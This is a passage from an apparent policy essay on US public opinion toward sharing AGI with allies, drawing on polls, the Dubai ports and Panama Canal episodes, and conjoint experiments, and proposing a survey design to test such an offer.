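Experiments measure opinion minutes after a single cue. Republican opinion on Ukraine is a harder test, because Trump has been sending cues about it for years. In April 2024, when Trump was about to become the party's nominee again, House Republicans voted 112 to 101 against a large aid package for Ukraine, which passed with Democratic votes. Republican voters were therefore hearing both sides from their own party. Trump went much further after returning to office. In October 2026 he announced a deal to import Russian diesel and waived sanctions for it, and in November he met Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

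The Chicago Council began interviewing people the day after reports of that summit. Smeltz reports that 70 percent, including majorities in both parties, opposed lifting sanctions to buy the diesel. Majorities in both parties also wanted more sanctions on Russia. Republicans hadn't switched their sympathies to Russia, either. Only 3 percent of voters sided with Russia in YouGov's October poll. Even if all of them were Republicans, and Republicans made up only a third of voters, that would be 9 percent of Republicans.

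Trump may have had more influence on how much Americans want to do for Ukraine. Overall public support for more military aid fell from 62 percent in the Council's 2025 survey to 58 percent in July 2026, and another 9 points by November. But most of the decline came in 2026, alongside warnings about American weapons stockpiles. If people had simply adopted the president's position, most of it should have come in 2025, when Trump changed the policy, so events may explain the decline as well as his influence does.

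Public support for NATO has lasted even longer under a hostile leader. Jentleson's *Why 'America First' Has Prevailed* reports that while Trump was calling the alliance "obsolete", 63 percent of Americans supported it, as did 51 percent of his core supporters. About a decade later, a majority of Republicans still wanted to keep or increase the U.S. commitment to NATO.

One explanation is that people were already inclined to favor alliances, as Kertzer and Zeitzoff's results would suggest. Another is that many other prominent Republicans went on supporting NATO, so their voters received other cues besides Trump's. Both are probably true, but neither would help an AGI agreement much at first. Because the agreement would be new, the public would have no decades-old habit of supporting it, and the first leaders to describe it could have unusual influence.

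### What people vote on

A president who can't change public opinion may still be free to ignore it, depending on the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to people when they vote or judge a government. *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans in July 2026 what would matter most to their vote that November. Thirty-seven percent named inflation and the cost of living, 19 percent government corruption and 19 percent control of Congress. Two percent named the war with Iran, although 68 percent thought it hadn't been worth fighting.

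If 2 percent of voters care that much about a war, hardly any will base their vote on an agreement about AI deployment. But 86 percent of Americans told the Council that the war was bad for the cost of living, so some of the people who named inflation were voting partly on the war. *US Foreign Policy Leaders Say America Should Take an Active Role* (Busby, Tama and Monten, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' defeat in the midterms. An AGI agreement could influence votes in the same indirect way if voters connected it with layoffs or electricity bills.

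People seem to care more about allies when they don't have to choose one issue. They can call many issues very important in a survey, but they have only one vote for each office. *Affordability vs. Accountability* (Smeltz and Dong 2026) reports that in November 2026, 53 percent called improving relations with US allies a very important priority for the new Congress, and 46 percent said the same of regulating AI. The cost of living came first, at 69 percent.

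Trump's "America First" policies have lasted even though most Americans disagree with many of them, partly because these issues are a low priority for the public. For example, 71 percent of Americans supported the Paris climate agreement in 2016, but Trump withdrew from it.

Jentleson, writing for the Chicago Council, offers a more psychological explanation. The United States stood apart from the world for much of its history and sat atop it after 1945. Now it is "amidst" the world, exposed to events it can't control, and many Americans find that upsetting. "America First" reassures them that the country can once again go it alone or be number one, whatever they think of a particular treaty.

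This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody has measured how much of Trump's support comes from that reassurance. Salience is the simpler explanation, because a voter who liked the Paris agreement could still vote for Trump because of inflation. If salience is the right explanation, an administration could make almost any offer on AGI that voters didn't connect with their own lives. If Jentleson is right, a shared project would do better presented as a way for America to lead its allies than as an admission that it needs them, and an allied veto would be hard to present as leadership.

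### How a port deal became a national issue

An administration can't count on an issue staying obscure. In October 2005, Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai in the United Arab Emirates, approached the British port operator P&O about a takeover. P&O ran terminals or handled cargo at 21 American ports. The Emirates were a U.S. security partner but not a treaty ally.

For months hardly anyone in the United States objected to the deal. *DP World and U.S. Port Security* (Beisecker, 2006) cites a White House count of at least 162 mentions in the international press between October and January. On January 17, 2006, the federal committee that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks approved the deal. Jim Kolbe, a Republican congressman, later said that the committee had followed its normal procedures and that nobody involved had seen a risk to national security, according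 to a summary of his remarks (Carnegie Endowment, 2006).

On February 10 a rival bidder from Singapore dropped out. The next day an Associated Press article described the Emirates as "a country with ties to the September 11th hijackers". An American company that was P&O's partner in Miami began lobbying Democrats in Congress to stop the deal. Within days Senator Charles Schumer, a conservative think tank and talk radio hosts were attacking the sale.

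Congress was in recess, so members facing election that year were at home with angry constituents, and the administration had told them nothing about the deal. Many repeated the mistaken claim that Dubai was buying whole ports, when it was buying contracts to use particular terminals. In New Orleans, for example, P&O was one of eight operators. American dockworkers would have kept handling the cargo, and the Coast Guard and customs officers would have kept their security duties.

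New Jersey sued on February 24, and two days later the company agreed to a further 45-day investigation. By February 28, CNN's *Lou Dobbs Tonight* (2006) reported that Republicans were "deeply split". On March 9 the Republican leaders of the Senate and the House, Bill Frist and Dennis Hastert, told President George W. Bush that he didn't have the votes. Shortly afterwards, less than four weeks after the Associated Press article, the company announced that it would transfer its American operations to a US entity (CNN, 2006).

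Most Americans opposed the Dubai ports deal. Moore (2006), in *Americans Opposed to Ports Sale to Dubai*, reported a Gallup poll from around the start of March in which 66 percent opposed it and 17 percent favored it. Fox News' *Most Oppose Port Deal* (2006) had almost the same result, 69 to 17. Even Republicans, members of Bush's own party, opposed it by 53 percent to 27. Bush's efforts to win support for the deal had no measurable effect. Support went from 17 to 19 percent in two weeks, according to Rasmussen Reports' *No Increase in Support for Dubai Ports Deal*.

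The leader-driven view can account for some of this. Republican leaders were divided, so Republican voters could follow a Republican and still oppose the president. But Gallup's figures suggest that leaders didn't create the public's dislike of the deal. Among people following the news very closely, 75 percent were opposed, 22 percent were in favor and 4 percent had no opinion. Among those hardly following it, the figures were 50, 9 and 41 percent. Among those with an opinion, the inattentive were slightly more opposed than the attentive, by 85 percent to 77. Attention mostly made opposition more intense, with 63 percent of the most attentive strongly opposed, compared with 20 percent of the least attentive.

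Opposition also depended on which country was involved. Seventy-one percent would have let British companies own port operations, compared with 45 percent for French companies, 40 percent for companies from friendly Arab countries and 31 percent for Chinese companies. An ABC News/*Washington Post* poll seems to contradict this, since half of its respondents opposed the deal mainly because they thought no foreign company should manage an American port. If the two polls are comparable, at least 21 percent of the public (71 + 50 − 100) must have held both views, presumably because they weren't thinking of Britain when asked about foreign companies.

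The wording of the question could even reverse the result. *Public Opposes Foreign Companies Owning U.S. Seaport Operations* (Moore, 2006) describes an experiment Gallup ran after the deal collapsed. Gallup asked half its sample about a bill to "prevent any foreign-owned company" from owning port operations, and 38 percent favored it while 58 percent opposed it. It asked the other half about a bill to "allow only U.S. companies" to own them, which would do the same thing, and 68 percent favored it while 25 percent opposed it. Moore thought the first version had confused people with something like a double negative.

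Congress did not appear to lose public support for stopping the deal. In a survey that began the day before the company gave up, the Pew Research Center found that 58 percent thought Congress had acted appropriately. The same share were at least somewhat concerned that the United States might have angered important allies in the Middle East, which means many people approved of what Congress did despite this concern. Bush's approval rating fell to 33 percent, then the lowest of his presidency, though the war in Iraq was hurting it too.

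### What an AGI agreement would have in common with it

An agreement to share AGI would also give foreigners a role in something Americans consider vital to their security, and few people would understand the details. "They're selling our ports" was a false description of the Dubai deal, but it was easy to repeat. Someone could say "they're giving away our AI" about any agreement, from one offering API access to one handing over a full copy of the model weights. Any American AI company that the agreement left out, or that expected to lose money from it, would have the same motive to lobby against it as P&O's partner in Miami had to lobby against the Dubai deal.

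Public support would also depend on the choice of partners. Choosing Britain would probably provoke the least opposition. The 2006 figures for France, a NATO member, suggest that a treaty alliance alone isn't enough to win public support.

An agreement to share AI with allies would be harder to keep secret than the Dubai port deal was in 2006. That deal went unnoticed for months because hardly anyone was thinking about port terminals. AI is in the news every day, and half of Americans in El Baz and Bach's survey called it a critical threat to the country. If an administration told Congress only after signing, members would have the same grievance they had about the Dubai deal and, before that, the Quebec Agreement.

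An AGI agreement would have some advantages over the Dubai Ports World deal. The ports deal offered American voters no benefit they could notice, while an AGI project could bring in allied money, chips and scientists, and perhaps an extra check on safety. An administration would also have time to recruit supporters in both parties before announcing the agreement. The Bush administration didn't recruit any before the ports deal because it expected no controversy.

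But the Dubai deal was a much smaller concession than an allied veto over AGI would be. It gave a foreign company a business under American regulation, with no say over American policy. If Congress could not accept that from a partner, the veto would need far more preparation.

### What leaders think of allies and of the public

The leaders who would give the public cues about AGI are mostly friendly to allies. In 2026 the University of Texas at Austin and the Chicago Council surveyed 449 foreign policy leaders from the government, Congress, think tanks, interest groups, the media and universities. Busby and colleagues report that 93 percent wanted the United States to take an active part in world affairs, as did 83 percent of the Republicans. The survey also found strong agreement between the parties on supporting NATO and on using force to defend European allies under attack.

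The same leaders disagreed sharply about Trump's main policies. Ninety-eight percent of the Democrats called the Iran war the wrong decision, while 58 percent of the Republicans called it correct. All of the Democrats said tariffs were bad for the American economy, while 53 percent of the Republicans said they were good. The leaders seem to agree about alliances in general but divide by party over policies associated with a particular president, as an AGI agreement would be from the start.

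Voters have never heard of most of these 449 experts, so the experts' cues matter less than a president's. But Busby and colleagues expect such experts to advise the candidates in 2028, and insiders like these could raise Saunders's "fire alarm".

Leaders may also hold back from an offer because they misjudge what the public would accept. In seven surveys between 2004 and 2024, thousands of foreign policy leaders guessed what share of Americans held various opinions, and researchers compared the guesses with polls of the public. The guesses had almost no correlation with the poll results (0.06, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Most errors were in the same direction. Ninety-one percent of the leaders overestimated how many Americans wanted to reduce the commitment to NATO, and 97 percent overestimated opposition to moving supply chains to allied countries if that meant higher prices.

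An experiment in 2018 found that leaders made a similar error. Americans' support for a military intervention was 19 points higher when they read that NATO supported it than when they read that NATO opposed it. Leaders guessed the difference would be 4 points. Ordinary Americans were better than the leaders at guessing what other Americans thought.

These mistakes may have affected policy. Some historians argue that the Clinton administration withdrew from Somalia in 1993 because it assumed the public would turn against the mission, when polls showed more support for staying than the White House thought.

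This evidence supports the wide-room view that officials overestimate the public's isolationism. But the leaders were guessing at opinion on subjects such as NATO, trade and aid to Ukraine. They could be wrong about those and still be right to worry about how the public would react to an allied veto. In 2006 the Bush administration made the opposite mistake. An administration considering an offer on AGI would do better to poll people on the offer's actual terms than to trust its instincts.

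### The new Congress

Republicans will control Congress until January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers and Hakeem Jeffries is due to become speaker of the House. The change mainly adds another group that can stop an AGI agreement, even though Democratic voters are more willing than Republican voters to compromise with allies. Democrats will be able to hold hearings on any offer Trump makes and refuse to fund it. Republicans will still have more than enough senators to block a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote.

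The change also affects which cues the public would hear. If Trump proposed sharing AGI with allies, many Republicans would probably follow him, and Democratic leaders would have to choose between supporting the allies and opposing Trump. Democratic voters might support the idea slightly less because it was his, as they did with defending South Korea. If Democrats in Congress proposed it first, they would risk making it a partisan issue, and Guisinger and Saunders found that nonpartisan experts have little influence on opinion about such issues.

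Allies could also approach Congress themselves. *To Build Ties with America, Europe Should Bypass the White House* (van Rij and Green, 2026) argues that European governments should work with Congress and the states now to strengthen long-term relations. This could help them find supporters in both parties for an AGI agreement. It is less likely to get them access to the best models while Trump is in office, since the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's in June without asking Congress.

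## How the terms of an offer could change support

In September 1977, Jimmy Carter signed two treaties to hand the Panama Canal over to Panama at the end of 1999. Americans had built the canal, and Ronald Reagan had nearly won the Republican nomination the year before while arguing that they should keep it. In a CBS News/*New York Times* poll in October 1977, 29 percent of the public approved of the treaties and 49 percent disapproved.

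The pollsters then asked the same people whether they would approve of the treaties if American troops could go in at any time to make sure that every country's ships could use the canal. On that condition, 63 percent approved and 24 percent disapproved.

Part of the swing probably shows what better information would have done. One of the treaties did give the United States a lasting right to defend the canal's neutrality, and many respondents presumably didn't know that. Another part may come from the format, because people heard a reassuring fact but no reply from an opponent, for example that American troops would find the canal harder to defend once they had left their bases beside it. Respondents had no time to rethink the canal between the two questions, so this wasn't a change of opinion in the ordinary sense.

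To tell whether opinion changed, one has to compare answers to the same question over time. Approval on the plain CBS/*Times* question stayed at around three in ten into 1978. The Opinion Research Corporation asked whether the United States should keep "ownership and control" of the canal or turn both over to Panama, and more than 70 percent wanted to keep them in 1977 and again in early 1978. Gallup's question mentioned the right to defend the canal, and in January 1978 it found 45 percent in favor and 42 percent against. The title of Bernard Roshco's 1978 review in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, "Polling on Panama—Si; Don't Know; Hell, No!", describes this range of results fairly well. Gallup had found more opponents than supporters in the autumn, so a few points of movement may have been real. But comparing Gallup's January figure with the Opinion Research Corporation's from 1977 would wrongly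 suggest a large shift toward the treaties. Ted Smith and Michael Hogan reviewed the polls in 1987 and concluded that the widely reported swing hadn't happened.

The Senate approved both Panama Canal treaties in spring 1978, each by one vote more than required, after adding stronger language on the right to defend the canal.

The equivalent for AGI would be an agreement that gave allies a vote but let the United States act alone in an emergency. Such a clause might win over many Americans, but it would make the vote worth less to the allies. They might also resent it, as many Panamanians resented the language that reassured Americans and read it as a license to intervene.

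### A conjoint experiment on climate treaties

The canal pollsters changed one term, but an offer on AGI would have half a dozen terms, and a conjoint experiment can vary them all at once. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve 2012; final version 2013) used this method to find out what kind of climate treaty people would accept. YouGov ran the survey in the summer of 2012 with 2,500 Americans and 2,000 people each in France, Germany and Britain.

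Each person saw two imaginary treaties side by side and chose one, then did the same with three more pairs. The treaties had six features:

- the monthly cost to an average household, at five levels equivalent to between 0.5 and 2.5 percent of GDP
- the rule for dividing costs among countries (four versions, such as "only rich countries pay")
- the number of countries taking part (20, 80 or 160)
- the share of the world's emissions those countries produced (40, 60 or 80 percent)
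- who would check that countries kept their promises (their own governments, an independent commission, the United Nations or Greenpeace)
- the penalty for missing a target (none, low, medium or high)

That makes 2,880 possible treaties (5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4), and each person saw at most eight. A computer picked every value at random, so treaties that cost $107 a month were, on average, like the cheaper ones in every other respect. If people chose them less often, the cost must have been the reason.

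Cost mattered most. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP, or from about $53 to $107 a month for an American household, cut the chance that people would choose a treaty by 10 percentage points. Further increases had roughly proportional effects. Expanding a treaty from 20 countries to 80 raised the chance by 9 points, and expanding it to 160 raised it by 15. People also preferred treaties under which poor countries paid something over those under which only rich countries paid, by 5 to 7 points.

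Enforcement terms had less consistent effects. In the four countries combined, a low penalty made a treaty more popular than no penalty, but medium and high penalties made it less popular. Americans didn't like even the low penalty. People preferred an independent commission to governments monitoring themselves, but monitoring by the UN or Greenpeace reduced support among those already lukewarm about climate cooperation.

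Respondents had to choose one treaty from each pair, so a treaty could do well even if most people would rather have neither. Bechtel and Scheve therefore also asked how people would vote on each treaty in a referendum. According to *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan 2013), better design turned majority rejection into majority acceptance in the three European countries. In the United States, it raised support from 29 to 47 percent, a large gain but still short of a majority.

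Americans would not necessarily like an AGI project better the more countries joined it. A country that joins a climate treaty takes on part of the burden, while one that joins an AGI project may bring money or chips but also takes a share of the profits, perhaps gets a vote, and becomes one more place secrets could leak from. Bechtel and Scheve have some evidence on why the number of countries mattered for climate treaties. Before the experiment, respondents played a game in which they could give part of a gift card to another player. Those who matched the other player's generosity were almost twice as sensitive to participation in the treaty as those who didn't. If the same motive applies to AGI, support would depend on what allies put in, and adding allies would raise it only if they all contributed.

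### Experiments on Ukraine and on AI

*Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression*, by Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner, reports a more recent experiment that comes closer to defense cooperation. In it, 10,011 people in the United States and four European countries chose between strategies for supporting Ukraine. The strategies differed in nine ways, including the territory Ukraine would lose, the number of people killed, the cost of aid and the risk of a Russian nuclear strike.

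People were 9 points less likely to choose a strategy with a 10 percent risk of a nuclear strike than one with no risk. The worst political outcome, in which Ukraine lost the most territory and Russia had influence over its government, reduced support for a strategy by 22 points. Tripling total aid, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the donor's GDP, reduced support by only about 5 points. Rudolph and colleagues conclude that economic costs hardly limit support.

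Cost had a smaller effect in the Ukraine experiment than in the climate experiment, mostly because the Ukraine experiment tested a narrower range of costs. Each extra 0.1 percent of GDP reduced support by about 2 points for a climate treaty (10 ÷ 5) and about 1.3 points for a Ukraine strategy (5.1 ÷ 4). Respondents in the Ukraine experiment also saw the cost as a national total in billions, while those in the climate experiment saw a monthly household bill, which is easier to resent. An administration would naturally describe the cost of its AGI offer as a national total, and its opponents would describe it as a household bill.

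The averages also hid large differences between respondents. Whether Ukraine kept all its territory or ceded everything up to the 2023 front line changed support by 25 points among the quarter of respondents with the most pro-Western attitudes, but made practically no difference among the most anti-Western quarter. An average figure for how much Americans mind an allied veto could hide similar differences.

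The best experiment on AI itself is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, chose one proposal from each of nine pairs for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

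Across the seven countries, a proposal was 12 points more likely to win if it aimed at safety, about four times the effect of either of the other features. Americans had one of the stronger preferences for safety, and they preferred governments to firms. But they showed no clear preference between national and international regulation, while people in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules.

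With some 18,000 choices by Americans, even a fairly small preference would probably have shown up. The average American therefore seems close to indifferent about whether AI regulation is international, though that average could combine strong supporters and strong opponents of international rules. In the sample as a whole, people willing to give up some sovereignty to solve global problems favored international regulation more than those who weren't. The indifference suggests that an AGI agreement would neither gain nor lose much support by being international, and would gain more by looking safe. However, the experiment was about who regulates AI, and none of the proposals let a foreign government stop an American project.

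An agreement would also need rules for an ally that breaks it, for instance by letting secrets leak. The Loop's *What Americans really think when European allies don't cooperate* describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans on how Washington should respond to uncooperative allies. Respondents strongly rejected doing nothing and overwhelmingly approved of economic sanctions and cuts in military support. An offer that spelled out how the United States could punish a breach might win more support than one that relied on goodwill. Americans were unenthusiastic about penalties in the climate experiment, but those penalties could have applied to the United States.

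### Hearing both sides first

People in a conjoint experiment read a list of terms but no arguments against their choice. Respondents to surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation read arguments on both sides before they answer.

As with the treaty on autonomous weapons, this format raises support partly by getting undecided people to choose. In a standard YouGov poll from March 2019, 44 percent of Americans supported membership in NATO and 10 percent opposed it, while the rest took neither side or didn't answer. In the Maryland program's survey that year, 83 percent wanted to stay in NATO, according to Voice of the People. Among the people in the YouGov poll who took a side, 81 percent were supporters (44 ÷ 54), so the balance of opinion was nearly the same in both surveys.

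The method also shows that finding an argument convincing is weak evidence that people will choose the policy it supports. Among the program's respondents, 56 percent found the argument for threatening European allies over their low defense spending convincing, but only 12 percent chose to do it. Among Republicans, the figures were about 76 and 20 percent. Most Americans could likewise be convinced by "We built it, so we should control it" and still choose to share the technology if they were offered better terms.

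AGI would be a harder subject for this method than NATO. Most people have heard of NATO before they read a briefing on it, and many already have a leaning. A briefing on a plan to give allies votes over AGI might be the first thing a respondent had read on the subject, so whoever wrote it would have a lot of influence over the result.

### The missing survey

Nobody seems to have tested an offer of AGI to allies in any of these ways. A conjoint experiment could do so by varying the features in this table.

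| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What allies get | Access through an API; a part in development; a share of the profits; votes on deployment; a veto over deployment |
| Partners | Britain; Japan and South Korea; the eight other founders in Forethought's plan; India |
| What allies pay | Nothing; a tenth of the cost; half of the cost |
| Security | No safeguards mentioned; US vetting of allied staff; vetting and US inspection of allied sites |
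| US veto | The United States can block any decision; it can be outvoted |
| Who proposes it | A Democratic president; a Republican president |

India is on the list because it has no defense treaty with the United States, so including it would help show whether being a formal ally affects support. *Allies and partners* (2025) gives some reason to think it does. In the experiment it reports, 2,021 Americans read about Chinese aggression against another country in the region, and their responses depended on the kind of relationship that country had with Washington.

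The US veto should vary only in offers that include votes or an allied veto, because allies that only have access can't outvote anyone. This restriction leaves 252 possible offers from each president.

An offer on AGI could easily include more terms, such as a promise that Americans would get the newest models first. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* points out that politicians had strong incentives to give their own people priority for Covid vaccines. But respondents have limited patience. More than four in ten of Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions, even though the proposals had only three features.

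Respondents should choose between two offers, as in the climate study, and then say whether they support or oppose each one, with "don't know" as an option. Without the second question, the survey would show which offer people prefer but not whether they support either. All respondents should read the same plain definition of AGI. A random half should also read arguments on both sides before choosing, including the strongest ones about leaks, lost jobs and loss of control.

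Unlike the other features, the president's party should be chosen at random once for each respondent and stay the same in every offer they see. If one offer came from a Democrat and the one beside it from a Republican, many people would look at the party and ignore the rest. The president should also be unnamed, so that nobody is simply voting on Donald Trump. Measuring the effect of party then means comparing two separate groups of people, which determines how large the survey has to be.

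Suppose that support is near 50 percent and the researchers want to detect a 5-point difference between the groups. They accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference when there is none (5 percent significance), and want an 80 percent chance of finding a real one (80 percent power). These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and each group must contain about

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people.

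Two groups would require 3,140 respondents in total. If weighting reduced precision as much as it did for Republicans in AP-NORC's February 2026 poll, where the design effect was 1.6, the survey would need about 5,000. Most national polls interview between 1,000 and 2,500 people, so they could easily miss an effect of this size.

The leader-driven view, though, predicts that Democrats and Republicans will move in opposite directions, so the overall difference between the two presidents could be zero. If a Republican sponsor raised support by 5 points among Republicans and lowered it by 5 among Democrats, the gap between those effects would be 10 points. Detecting that gap takes about 785 people in each of four groups (each party's voters under each president), which again comes to 3,140, provided the groups are equal in size and independents are recruited in addition. Testing the other features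 takes fewer people because each respondent judges several offers, although ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people.

The strongest evidence for the wide-room view would be that a majority supported offers that included profits or votes, that Republicans were at least evenly divided, and that both results held among people who had read the objections. The view would be hard to defend if only offers of access met these conditions.

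If the narrow-room view is right, support should fall below half as soon as allies get a share of the profits or a veto, and allied payments and safeguards shouldn't restore a majority. The US veto would be especially informative, because if it made an otherwise unpopular offer popular, as the right to send troops did for the canal treaties, then control is what people were protecting. A large drop in support among the respondents who had read the arguments would also be evidence for this view.

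If the leader-driven view is right, the president's party should change partisans' support more than any of the terms do. A second round of the survey two months later would show how many people change their answers. Unstable answers would show that people had no settled opinion, but not that leaders could give them one.

The researchers should write down beforehand how large a drop in support would count as a collapse. Otherwise, both sides could cite a fall from 62 to 51 percent as evidence for their view. The answer may also depend on what allies are offered. Voters might take their president's word on allied access, which they care little about, but reject an allied veto no matter who proposed it.
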